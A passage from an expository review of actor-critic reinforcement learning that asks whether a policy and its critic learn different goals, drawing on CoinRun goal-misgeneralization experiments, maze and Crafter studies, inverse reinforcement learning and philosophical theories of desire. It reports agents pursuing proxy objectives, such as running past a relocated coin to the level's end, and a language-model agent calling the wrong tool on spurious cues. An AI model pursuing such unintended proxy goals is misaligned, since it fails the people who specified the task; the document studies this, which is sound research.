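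At first, a critic pretrained on 64 tasks led to a substantially higher success rate on unseen scenes and unseen objects than a new, randomly initialized critic. A random critic chooses more or less arbitrarily among the proposals, so this early lead shows that some of the learned ranking carried over. But after one round of further data collection and training, the new critic had caught up, and from then on it did better in both settings.

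The pretrained critic had learned useful information but seems to have been worse at learning more. Korniak and colleagues suggest that it had lost plasticity, the ability to keep adapting to new data, but they did not test this. A critic that performs well before further training may therefore still be a poor starting point for it.

Results for critics were more favourable in the paper's main experiment, which varied the number of training tasks from 1 to 144 and compared three methods. One used a critic to choose among the frozen policy's proposals, another trained the policy towards actions with high Q-values, and a third fine-tuned the policy on its own successful attempts without a critic. With enough training tasks, the two critic-based methods raised success rates by up to 58 percentage points on unseen scenes and 39 on unseen objects. Fine-tuning without a critic generalized much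 less.

The difference between the critic and the policy is clearer for wine bottles, which none of the methods had trained on. When the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks, adding bottle-shaped objects such as soap dispensers, the success rate of the critic with a frozen policy rose from 24% to 44%. Training the policy towards high Q-values gave a success rate of only 12%, well below that of the original policy. On forks, updating the policy worked better than freezing it. Korniak and colleagues conclude that policy updates help most with objects similar to the training ones and can hurt performance on less similar ones.

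The variety of training tasks mattered as well. Training on more scenes with a single object improved the critic's choices in new scenes. With new objects, success fell below the original policy's when there were few training scenes, then recovered as the number of scenes grew. Training on eight objects, with one scene each, raised success with new objects above the original policy's. In LIBERO, a benchmark whose tasks have less in common, training the critic on up to 64 tasks did not improve performance on unseen ones.

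### Does pretraining change the picture?

General knowledge from pretraining does not by itself make a model a good critic. When Shan and colleagues used GPT-5 to predict the success of Qwen3-8B-Base, its error was 0.129, while a critic they trained from Qwen3-8B-Base itself had an error of 0.051. GPT-5 may be better at the mathematics, but the value depends on which mistakes this policy will make. Starting from a larger pretrained model did not improve critics that output a number directly, but it did improve critics that could reason in text before predicting.

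Pretraining seems to change how critics fail. In the Procgen agents, gradients from the value loss could make a shared network learn level-specific features. A language model's critic is a separate copy, so its loss doesn't directly affect the policy's features. In these experiments, it mainly failed by missing changes within an answer. The robot critics are more like the game-playing ones. They depend on images that show only part of the situation, can learn misleading visual cues, and generalize better after training on more varied tasks.

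Only Shan and colleagues, on unfamiliar datasets, and Wang and colleagues, on AIME, compared a critic's predictions with estimated true values on new problems. Both used mathematical language models, and most of the problems were also mathematical. Korniak and colleagues tested how well a robot critic ranked actions, but not how accurate its values were. It therefore remains unclear whether pretraining makes a robot critic's value predictions more accurate in unfamiliar situations, even where it helps the critic choose better actions.

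## Can a policy and its value function learn different goals?

Langosco and colleagues claimed that their CoinRun agent's policy and critic had each learned a different goal. This is a stronger claim than that the critic misjudges new situations, which may only mean it is inaccurate. They based their claim on what the agent did when the coin was moved, how the critic responded to images with and without a coin, and what happened when the agent could walk through the wall at the end of the level.

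### When the coin moves

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, too many for an agent to get far by memorizing layouts. The policy and critic had separate output networks on top of shared convolutional layers. Neither had memory, so both depended only on the current image. The coin was always next to the end wall during training but was placed randomly during testing.

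The agent still avoided the hazards, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. It collected some coins by accident because they often lay in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a simple program that chose at random among three rightward actions. They think the agent's skill at avoiding hazards plausibly explains the difference. When the agent had passed the coin and reached the wall, it kept jumping against the wall.

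The result doesn't depend on PPO. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues reproduced it at DeepMind with a different algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. Their agents' average score over ten training runs was nearly the same whether the coin was visible or invisible. In a similar check by Langosco and colleagues, the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the policy may respond to the coin a little.

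When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer, and more randomization reduced it further. An agent that always ran right would lose little reward in this mixture, because if it still got the coin in 55% of the altered levels, it would miss the coin in less than 1% of all levels. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

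If the exceptions are much rarer than 2%, ordinary training may not be enough. Suppose one level in 10,000 has a misplaced coin. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.01% of the average return, so it is still almost optimal. But in that one level its *regret*, the best possible return minus its own, can be as large as the whole reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can persist after training that approximately maximizes the average return, but not after training that approximately minimizes the worst-case expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were less prone to goal misgeneralization than training on randomly sampled levels, although they didn't always find the policy that minimizes worst-case expected regret.

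Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal after the original training. Their program collected images from 50 test levels, without rewards, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A human chose the coin function with one bit of feedback, and the agent trained further on it. The agent then got the coin in 71.7% of test levels.

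### What the critic responds to

All these results concern the policy. To study the critic, Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's output for each group. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. At every stage, whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference.

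The end of the level is the most informative stage. In training, the end wall and the coin always appeared together, so both predicted reward equally well. In a test level, an agent that has passed the coin and reached the wall will usually earn nothing, because it keeps pushing right. The critic's output was high at the wall even without a coin there. The critic therefore overestimated what its own policy would earn, whether or not it has a goal.

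Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel would change the critic's output. These highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The maps are weaker evidence than the averages because it was often hard to tell whether an object raised or lowered the value. Saws, for example, sometimes appeared to raise it even though they kill the agent. Langosco and colleagues therefore relied only on the size of each effect, and they acknowledge that the coin might still matter somewhat.

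An earlier critic did respond to coins. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) studied a PPO agent trained on the original version of CoinRun and found internal features that detected coins, saws, enemies and walls. The critic's estimated chance of success once rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. The shape was next to a wall, where a coin would normally be.

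*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an informal report on the goal misgeneralization experiments, describes tests of this older agent in levels where the coin had been moved. The agent also ran past the coin to the end of the level. The attribution tools generally no longer showed the coin raising the value estimate, and several features that mixed coins with saws or coloured ground replaced the one that had clearly detected coins.

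In a comment on the report, Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he questioned the analysis of its features. The test levels came from the newer version of the game, which looks slightly different, so the coin's position wasn't the only change. The team had also used the altered levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their effect on the value. The method could have missed a coin feature because it had too little effect on the value in those levels.

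In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used a different method to look for the coin in a CoinRun policy's features. They trained a second policy to choose, at each step, whether the original policy or an expert should act. When this second policy received the raw image, it chose the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it received only the original policy's last layer of features, it chose the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges.

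Trinh and colleagues suggest that the original agent's features didn't represent the coin at all. If so, a critic using the same features couldn't respond to the coin either, which would fit the results from the 950 images. But the second policy might also have ignored information in its features, since asking for help near ledges already worked well.

### The permeable wall

When the end wall is solid, a policy that heads for the wall behaves the same as one that heads right. The 2021 report therefore concluded that the policy and critic both favoured the same proxy over the coin. To tell the two policies apart, Langosco and colleagues then built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall.

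The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and walked through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's output peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall. Langosco and colleagues argue that a policy consistent with the critic would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. They conclude that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall while the policy had learned to move right, so the policy followed "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

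This agent did not stop at the wall in any of 114 cases, which would have been unlikely if its true stopping rate were above 3%. The behaviour is therefore not in doubt, but it is less clear whether it shows two goals.

### Does a peak in value mean "stay here"?

The best action in a high-value state can be to leave it. In the three-platform version of CoinRun, the last platform has the highest value, 8, but the best action there is to jump off. Jumping earns 10, while waiting one step and then playing as before is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. In the real game, the coin was beside the wall throughout training, so even a perfectly accurate critic would have had its highest values near the wall.

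There is still a sense in which the critic and the policy disagree. Suppose the critic outputs 9 at the wall and 6 beyond it, and walking through earns no reward. The one-step score that PPO would compute for walking through is

$$\delta = 0 + 0.999 \times 6 - 9 \approx -3.0$$

while staying put scores about −0.01. If training had continued in these levels, the critic's scores would at first have discouraged the move that the policy made every time. But a frozen agent never computes these scores. They also depend on what happens after the agent passes through the wall, which neither the policy nor the critic had any experience of.

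That lack of experience is a second problem for the test. Training episodes ended when the agent touched the coin, so the agent had never seen an image from beyond the wall. The critic's lower output there may reflect a preference for the wall, or it may be an arbitrary response to an unfamiliar image. The policy's actions there are equally hard to interpret. Moving right was usually a good action in training, so the network may output "right" unless something in the image prompts a different action.

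Reaching a wall is also different from staying at it. A policy that had learned to reach the wall would not have learned what to do next, because training never continued past that point. The table compares what several descriptions of the policy predict.

| Description of the policy | Coin moved, wall solid | Wall permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall and stay there | Runs to the wall | Stops at the wall |
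| Reach the wall, with nothing learned about what to do next | Runs to the wall | No clear prediction |
| Get as far right as possible | Runs to the wall | Walks through |
| Press right by default and avoid hazards | Runs to the wall | Walks through |

The agent ran to the solid wall and walked through the permeable one. This behavior rules out the first two descriptions but fits both of the last two, only one of which sounds like a goal.

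Researchers can sometimes settle such questions by reading the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision-tree policy in a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent reached the goal, but the tree had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on the agent's left, which made it follow the wall. A new tree trained with varied goal and lava positions solved the varied levels too. CoinRun policies have too many weights to read this way.

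### Are these goals stable?

The 114 episodes show how reliably the agent behaved, but not how reliably training leads the policy and critic to learn different goals. Langosco and colleagues report that the policies misgeneralized consistently across several training runs, but their figures for the critic are averages over images. They tested the critic only in CoinRun, with PPO and one network design.

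Maze experiments suggest caution about drawing conclusions from a few agents. Di Langosco et al. (2022) trained an agent to find a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it seemed to care about colour more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. Most of those trained to find a yellow line also preferred the gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem.

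The explanation seems to lie in how the network receives colour. It takes in each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent can learn to detect the yellow line through either channel, and the choice is arbitrary. An agent that relies on the green channel will tend to follow a green line, so it appears to pursue shape. Agents trained identically except for the random seed could end up with different preferences, even though they navigated equally well.

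An agent can also have a mixture of goals that a single label doesn't capture. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to find cheese in the top right corner, and it often went to the corner after they moved the cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one such agent, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, so "go to the top right corner" would be a poor description of this agent. A prediction based on three distances, such as how close the cheese was to the point where the routes split, was right 82.4% of the time.

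Mini and colleagues also found eleven network channels that tracked the cheese. Copying their activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This network therefore represented the cheese even though the agent sometimes ignored it, while the CoinRun features that Trinh and colleagues studied seemed not to represent the coin. An agent can apparently ignore its intended goal whether or not its network represents that goal.

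Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, describe goals in terms of graded preferences. They trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour, some of them with a second stage that had a different target. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including shapes and a colour it had never seen. For each agent, they gave every object a score and assumed that

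$$P(\text{reaches } A \text{ before } B) = \sigma\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second.

These results make it reasonable to talk about a policy's preferences in new situations, because one set of scores predicts many choices. The CoinRun critic has had no comparable test. The critic's output depends strongly on the end wall, while the policy keeps moving right even after passing the wall. The two therefore generalize differently, but it would take more evidence to show that they have different goals.

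### Why a correct critic might not help

Langosco and colleagues also warn that such differences could cause goal misgeneralization even when the critic has learned the true value function.

Suppose a critic gives the correct value for every CoinRun level, including those with the coin in the middle. During training, PPO uses it only to score actions in levels where the coin is at the end. Moving right scores well there because it leads to the coin, but the score doesn't include that reason, so "move right" and "move to the coin" both fit the scores. After training, the critic's correct values in the new levels have no effect on the policy.

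In Weltevrede and colleagues' simulated robot arm, the policy and critic had separate networks, and improving only the critic barely helped. In CoinRun, they share features, so if the critic learned to recognize the coin, the policy might be able to use the coin more easily. The policy would still need an incentive during training to do so, which could come from the 2% of training levels where running right doesn't always work.

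### Similar tests in 2025 and 2026

The replications by Shah, Armstrong and Trinh and their colleagues all tested the policy rather than the critic. Recent work on language models has also focused on what the agent does. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a confound much like the one in CoinRun. In training, factual questions came with a pair of tags and usually required a web search, while mathematics questions required a Python interpreter. When these tags appeared on a mathematics question, the agent called the search tool.

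The closest recent counterpart to the test with 950 images comes from Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They trained a PPO agent for 10 billion steps on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They then edited individual parts of the critic's input, leaving the rest unchanged. An agent in Crafter needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. They took 3,483 states from just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe.

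The critic gave the highest value to the version with both a diamond and the pickaxe in 95.6% of cases, against 25% for a random ranking. If it had merely associated diamonds with reward, the pickaxe would not have affected its ranking. The pickaxe alone doesn't explain the result either, because owning more items usually lowered the predicted value, as it meant that the agent had already collected most of the available rewards. In a similar test, the critic valued a ripe plant above an unripe one, which the agent can't yet eat, in 99.3% of 1,883 states.

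This critic responded to the object that gave the reward, while the CoinRun critic seemed not to, probably because their training data differed. Crafter generates a new map for every episode, and the agent can come across diamonds both before and after it has the right pickaxe. In CoinRun, the coin was always next to the wall during training. If that is the reason, randomly placed coins should change the critic as well as the policy, but Langosco and colleagues report the effect of the 2% only for the policy.

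Naderi and colleagues' main agent walked into lava in 69% of episodes, which ended the game. Crafter subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each health point lost but gives no penalty for dying in lava, so an agent that has few rewards left and is running out of food or water can do better by ending the episode. Just before the agent entered the lava, the critic's output was negative in 71.8% of cases, meaning that it predicted a net loss from there on. This bears on whether the policy and the critic learned different goals, although Naderi and colleagues didn't set out to compare them and trained the agent with a single random seed.

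The policy and critic seem to agree here, since the policy ended the game mostly when the critic predicted a loss. But V predicts the return from the policy's own behaviour, so if the policy is certain to step into the lava, the correct value is zero and a negative output is slightly wrong. Many values late in an episode were also close to zero, where a small error can change the sign. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often. The lava deaths were therefore a response to the reward as written, not goal misgeneralization.

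## Which component better predicts what an agent will do in unfamiliar situations?

For a frozen PPO agent, the policy is trivially the better predictor because it picks the actions. Anyone with its weights and the new observation can compute the probability of every action, and no objective inferred from the critic can predict the actions better. But computing those probabilities amounts to running the agent and watching it, which doesn't help someone who wants to know beforehand where a robot will go.

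A useful forecast has to be much shorter than the network it describes. Brown and Young note that a large enough set of variables can always capture an agent's behaviour, since one could list all 4.8 million weights of their maze agents. The comparison should therefore be between two compact objectives, such as "get to the wall" and "go right", one inferred from the policy's behaviour and the other from the critic's values. The better objective is the one that correctly predicts choices the observer hasn't yet seen.

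### Inferring an objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's actions. Usually, many reward functions explain them equally well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data and a correct assumption about how the agent chooses its actions.

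If the observer knows only which actions are optimal, any reward function that makes the same actions optimal will fit. Action probabilities can reveal more. Suppose the policy is Boltzmann-rational, which means that

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta A(s,a)}$$

where $A$ is the advantage under the best possible policy and $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. If this policy jumps with probability 0.8 and steps down with probability 0.2, the two advantages must differ by $\ln 4/\beta$, or about 1.39 when $\beta$ is 1. Trained policies need not follow this rule. The half-trained policy in the three-platform CoinRun jumped with probability 0.8 on every platform, although jumping mattered more on some platforms than on others.

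Skalse and colleagues show that an observer who sees only an optimal agent's paths can infer almost nothing about the reward in states the agent never visits. CoinRun episodes ended at the coin during training, for example, so an observer can't tell from recordings of them what the agent would pursue beyond the end wall.

The other result applies when the effects of actions change. If rewards can depend on the state that follows an action, even an exact Q function doesn't determine the reward for new outcomes. For an action whose effects have changed, we can choose any average reward and find a reward function that fits the old data and gives the action that average. For example, pushing right against a solid wall leaves the agent where it is, so if the wall becomes permeable, nothing learned there determines the reward for coming out on the other side. Watching the agent in several environments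 can reduce the ambiguity.

### Is there an objective to find?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent has a goal. The agents-and-devices test, which Langosco and colleagues adapted for their definition of goal misgeneralization, also allows for the possibility that it doesn't. Orseau, McGill and Legg introduced the test in *Agents and Devices* (2018), using a grid world with walls and four coloured balloons, where they chose the paths of a moving object themselves.

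The test compares two kinds of description for each path. One kind treats the object as a device that picks its next move from a table, using only its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. About 280 trillion such tables are possible. The other treats it as an agent that takes a best route to one of the balloons, apart from occasional errors. The scores below are the negative logarithms of the path's average probability under each kind of description, so a lower score means a better explanation.

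| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The result depends on which goals the observer allows. For the path that switches balloons, the agent description does better only because it lets the goal change occasionally. If the goal cannot change, the agent description scores 92.1 and the device description does better.

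Langosco and colleagues also scripted the paths in their grid world, so neither experiment applied the test to a trained network.

A simple reactive rule explains the wall-following path much better than a desire to avoid walls does. One description of the CoinRun policy is a similar rule, "press right by default and avoid hazards". In CoinRun, this rule and the goal "get as far right as possible" predict the same moves wherever the way ahead is open. They would differ in a level where the agent had to go left first to get further right. A table of reactions would need extra entries for such detours, all of which the goal already covers.

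Describing a policy by a goal can be useful even if it has no critic or search procedure. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays well even without AlphaGo's search. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of weights, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a lot.

### Inferring an objective from the critic

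The simplest way to infer an objective from a critic is to assume that the agent seeks high values. With Q, the observer assumes that the agent takes the action with the highest output. With V, the observer also needs to know where each action leads, and assumes that the agent "climbs V" by moving to the next state with the highest value.

*Human preferences as RL critic values*, a forum post, argues for looking at the critic. It proposes that human values may be much like a critic's outputs, and that a critic may offer a simpler way to interpret and edit an AI system's goals. This is appealing because an observer can get a single number from the critic for any state, without waiting for the agent to act.

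A state can have a high value because it is rewarding or because it leads to reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies AI agents that confuse a human's instrumental goals, which are useful for getting something else, with the human's terminal goals. An observer who treats every peak in the value function as a goal may confuse the agent's instrumental and terminal goals in the same way.

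One might try to remove the confusion by recovering the reward from V. If $V(s) = r + \gamma V(s')$ for each step, then the reward for that step should be $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$. Adding up these rewards over a route of $T$ steps, with the usual discounting, gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[V(s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})\big] = V(s_0)-\gamma^T V(s_T)$$

Every value between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. The end term shrinks towards zero on a long route, and it is exactly zero if the episode ends, because no reward follows. All complete routes from the same starting point therefore earn the same total recovered reward, $V(s_0)$.

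This is an extreme case of potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Shaping a reward of zero everywhere with $\Phi = -V$ gives the reward recovered from V. Every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero, so every policy is also optimal under the recovered reward.

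Even a perfectly accurate V therefore does not determine an objective by itself. An observer who also knows the policy and the environment can work out the average reward the policy collects in each state, but not the reward for actions it never takes. Skalse and colleagues proved that Q, by contrast, determines the average reward for every action in the environment it describes, though not after the effects of those actions change. Predicting that the agent will climb V also assumes something about how it uses its critic, and that assumption can be wrong.

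### A corridor with a peak in the middle

A hypothetical example shows how to compare the two kinds of objective. An agent moves through a corridor of seven positions, with a permeable wall at position 4, and can step only left or right. The critic's values are highest at the wall.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (wall) | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

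The agent walks from 0 to 6. One description is "move right", and the other is "step to the neighbouring position with the higher V". Each description allows a 5% chance of error per step.

For the first four steps, both descriptions predict a move to the right and give it a probability of 0.95. At position 4, the neighbours have values of 8 and 6, so climbing V means turning back. At position 5, it again means going left. "Climb V" therefore gives each of the last two steps a probability of only 0.05, and the ratio of the two likelihoods is

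$$\frac{0.95^6}{0.95^4 \times 0.05^2} = 19^2 = 361$$

An observer who began with no preference between the descriptions should now be 99.7% confident in "move right" over "climb V". All of the evidence comes from the last two steps. If the agent had only walked as far as the wall, the likelihood ratio would be 1, however many times the observer watched. The ratio also depends on the assumed error rate, and would be only 16 with a 20% chance of error.

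The same corridor shows that a peak in V doesn't necessarily mean the agent is rewarded for arriving there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward recovered from these values is −1 for stepping onto the wall's position and +4.6 for stepping off it to the right. The discounted total still doesn't depend on the route. After 100 steps, an agent that paced between positions 0 and 1 would have collected 5.00, the same as one that walked through the wall and paced at the far end.

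CoinRun's permeable wall gave a similar result. The location where the critic's value estimate peaked was a poor predictor of where the agent went next. This may not hold for every task. In Keys and Chests, another game from Langosco and colleagues, an agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It was sometimes distracted by the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen.

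A value function learned in those training mazes would probably rise whenever the agent picked up a key, because the next reward was then closer. "Climb V" might therefore have predicted the key collecting quite well. This is a guess, because the published analysis of the critic covers only CoinRun.

### The part that controls action

The "climb V" prediction failed in the corridor because the agent didn't use V to choose its steps. An agent that had the same critic but chose its steps differently could behave as predicted.

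| How the agent acts | Objective likely to forecast better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from a frozen policy, as in PPO | The policy's | Tested in CoinRun, with one network design |
| Takes the action with the highest Q | The one inferred from Q | Follows from the design, but the forecasts themselves are apparently untested |
| Searches, or chooses among proposals, using values | Depends on how much the critic can change | Researchers have measured success rates, but apparently not conflicts between goals |
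| Keeps learning while it acts | The policy's at first, perhaps the critic's for later changes | Apparently untested |

When an agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, its value function determines its policy. The triviality problem then returns because Q predicts each action by definition, and an observer still needs a compact description of Q.

An agent that has no policy and looks one step ahead with V would never get through the corridor. It would walk to position 4 and then move back and forth between 4 and 3, as "climb V" predicts.

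Many designs fall between these extremes. Suppose a frozen policy proposes several moves, each "right" with probability 0.95, and the agent takes the one leading to the highest V. At the wall, it goes through only if every proposal is "right". This happens 95% of the time with one proposal, 81% with four, and 19% with 32, the number Korniak and colleagues used for their robot. The policy and critic are the same in all three cases, but "move right" is the better forecast at the wall with one or four proposals, and "climb V" is better with 32. OPEX adjusts the policy's action using the gradient of Q, so the critic also influences the action, in proportion to the size of the adjustment.

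The experiments with such agents measured how often they succeeded. The results show that a critic can change what an agent does in new situations, but the experiments didn't test an agent in situations where its policy and critic would lead it to different goals.

### When the agent keeps learning

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the critic as a learned measuring instrument rather than a second agent. But if training continues in new situations, the critic's scores keep changing the policy, so they could be used to predict how the policy will change.

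Suppose no position in the corridor gives any reward and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The one-step scores, $0 + 0.9\,V(s') - V(s)$, are as follows.

| Position | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.7 | +1.0 |
| 4 (wall) | −2.8 | −4.6 |
| 5 | +3.0 | −0.6 |

At first the agent still walks through the wall nearly every time. But at positions 4 and 5 the average update makes turning back more likely, so the policy begins to change towards what "climb V" predicts.

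That forecast holds only for a limited time because the critic is learning too. Each time the agent walks through the wall without a reward, the one-step target for position 4 is only 5.4, which lowers the critic's estimate there from its peak of 10. The agent will start turning back only if the policy changes before that peak disappears. The critic also affects which experience the agent collects, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

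With $\lambda = 1$, both directions at position 4 score −10 if no reward follows, so the critic's peak doesn't favour either one on average. The critic should therefore be most useful as a forecast when $\lambda$ is low, and less useful at PPO's usual value of 0.95.

Whether a system keeps learning can affect whether it counts as an agent. A definition quoted in *discovering agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts a system as an agent only if it would adapt its policy when the effects of its actions change. A thermostat fails this test because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Most reinforcement learning agents would change their policy only after retraining, so the definition counts the training process as an agent. A frozen policy that does not respond to the change would also fail the test.

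### Predicting goals from the training history

An observer may be able to forecast an agent's goals without examining either the policy or the critic. Brown and Young tried to predict which objects their maze agents would pursue from a description of what each agent had trained on. They first analysed the preferences of 108 agents, and they also trained 190 more with an unrewarded distractor object in the maze.

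The method, latent policy gradients, represents each agent by ten numbers, $w$. An object's colour and shape form a list of features, $\phi$, and its predicted value is $v = \phi \cdot S w$. The matrix $S$, which is the same for all agents, describes how easily the agents learn each feature and how often they confuse one feature with another. If the maze contains only that object, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is $p = \sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

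The method then simulates training by adjusting $w$ to maximize

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of $p$ and $\tau$ controls how strongly the simulation favours uncertainty. Without a distractor, this is highest when $v = 1/\tau$. Each stage of simulated training therefore moves the target's value to $1/\tau$, and it does so with the smallest possible change to $w$.

If $w$ starts at zero and an agent trains on a red cross, the formula with the fitted numbers gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value, but a red diamond only 29%. The agent should therefore prefer matching shapes to matching colours. The real agent trained on a red cross did strongly prefer crosses to red objects. However, one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds, because the network learned to seek diamonds less readily than crosses.

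The formula also explains how learning an early goal can interfere with learning a later one. After training on the red cross, a black cross already has 69% of the simulation's target value. A second stage with the black cross as its goal only has to add the remaining 31%, so the agent learns little about black. Brown and Young saw the same effect in their agents. When the two goals shared a feature, the new feature in the second goal gained much less value than it otherwise would have.

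Across all 298 agents, in 87.7% of the object pairs where an agent showed a clear preference, the model correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The model's 57 shared parameters were fitted to these same agents, but overfitting seems to be slight. The average prediction error was 0.151 on these agents and 0.153 on agents left out of the fitting, compared with 0.368 for a forecast that gave every outcome the same probability.

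A version of the model given only the last training stage did clearly worse, with an error of 0.204. A version given both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model. So an agent's earlier training mattered, but the order of the stages explained little of the variation between agents.

The training history was still a weaker guide than the agent's own behaviour. Without the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the model's accuracy was 79.0%. The closest comparison is probably the 89.7% accuracy of the scores fitted to each agent's own choices. However, using the history makes it possible to forecast an agent's behaviour before anyone has trained it.

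The study doesn't show whether the critic would have done better or worse, because Brown and Young didn't use its values as a predictor. They used one algorithm (PPO), one network design and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed. They also knew in advance which features might matter, whereas in a game like CoinRun, an observer would first have to think of "distance to the right" as a possible goal.

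### What theories of desire imply about a split

Accurately predicting what an agent will do doesn't settle what it wants, if it wants anything. Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and their theories have different implications for an agent whose policy and critic seem to have different objectives.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is based on action. In its simplest form, an organism desires something if it is disposed to act to bring it about. Under this theory, only the policy determines what the frozen CoinRun agent desires. The agent is disposed to move right, even through a wall, so it desires to move right. The critic's high values at the wall are not a desire, because they don't dispose the frozen agent to do anything.

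Critics of the simple theory object that it turns tics into desires. A person who stutters is disposed to stutter but doesn't usually want to. A policy's default of pressing right may also be more like a tic than a desire. A common reply is that an organism desires a result only if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that result about. It is hard to say what the CoinRun policy believes, because it maps each image directly to action probabilities without separately predicting what its actions will lead to.

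An agent that searches is easier to fit into this version of the theory. Its predictions of the next state could serve as beliefs, and the critic's values could determine which results it pursues. Under an action-based theory, the critic would then be the place to look for the desire. As with forecasting, the answer depends on which part controls the action.

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder offers a learning-based theory, on which to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Desire doesn't require the ability to act, so a creature that could never move might still have desires. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan applies this theory to actor-critic systems and concludes that they can plausibly have desires, because they treat some things as rewards and produce a learning signal in response.

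On this view, the critic matters a great deal during training because its values help produce the scores that change the policy. In CoinRun, steps toward the end wall raised the critic's output, which reinforced those steps. The agent may plausibly have desired the wall while it was learning, even though the finished policy ran past it.

The coin is a less certain candidate. The game's program delivered the reward of 10 whether or not the network represented the coin, and Trinh and colleagues' experiment suggests that a CoinRun policy's features may not have represented it. If the agent never represented the coin, it couldn't have used that representation to drive learning, so on Schroeder's definition it never desired the coin.

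Freezing the agent's weights raises another difficulty for this theory. If a desire requires ongoing learning, the agent loses its desires when training stops, even though its behaviour stays the same. If a desire only requires that the critic's values would drive learning if training resumed, the agent could keep a desire for the wall while walking through it every time.
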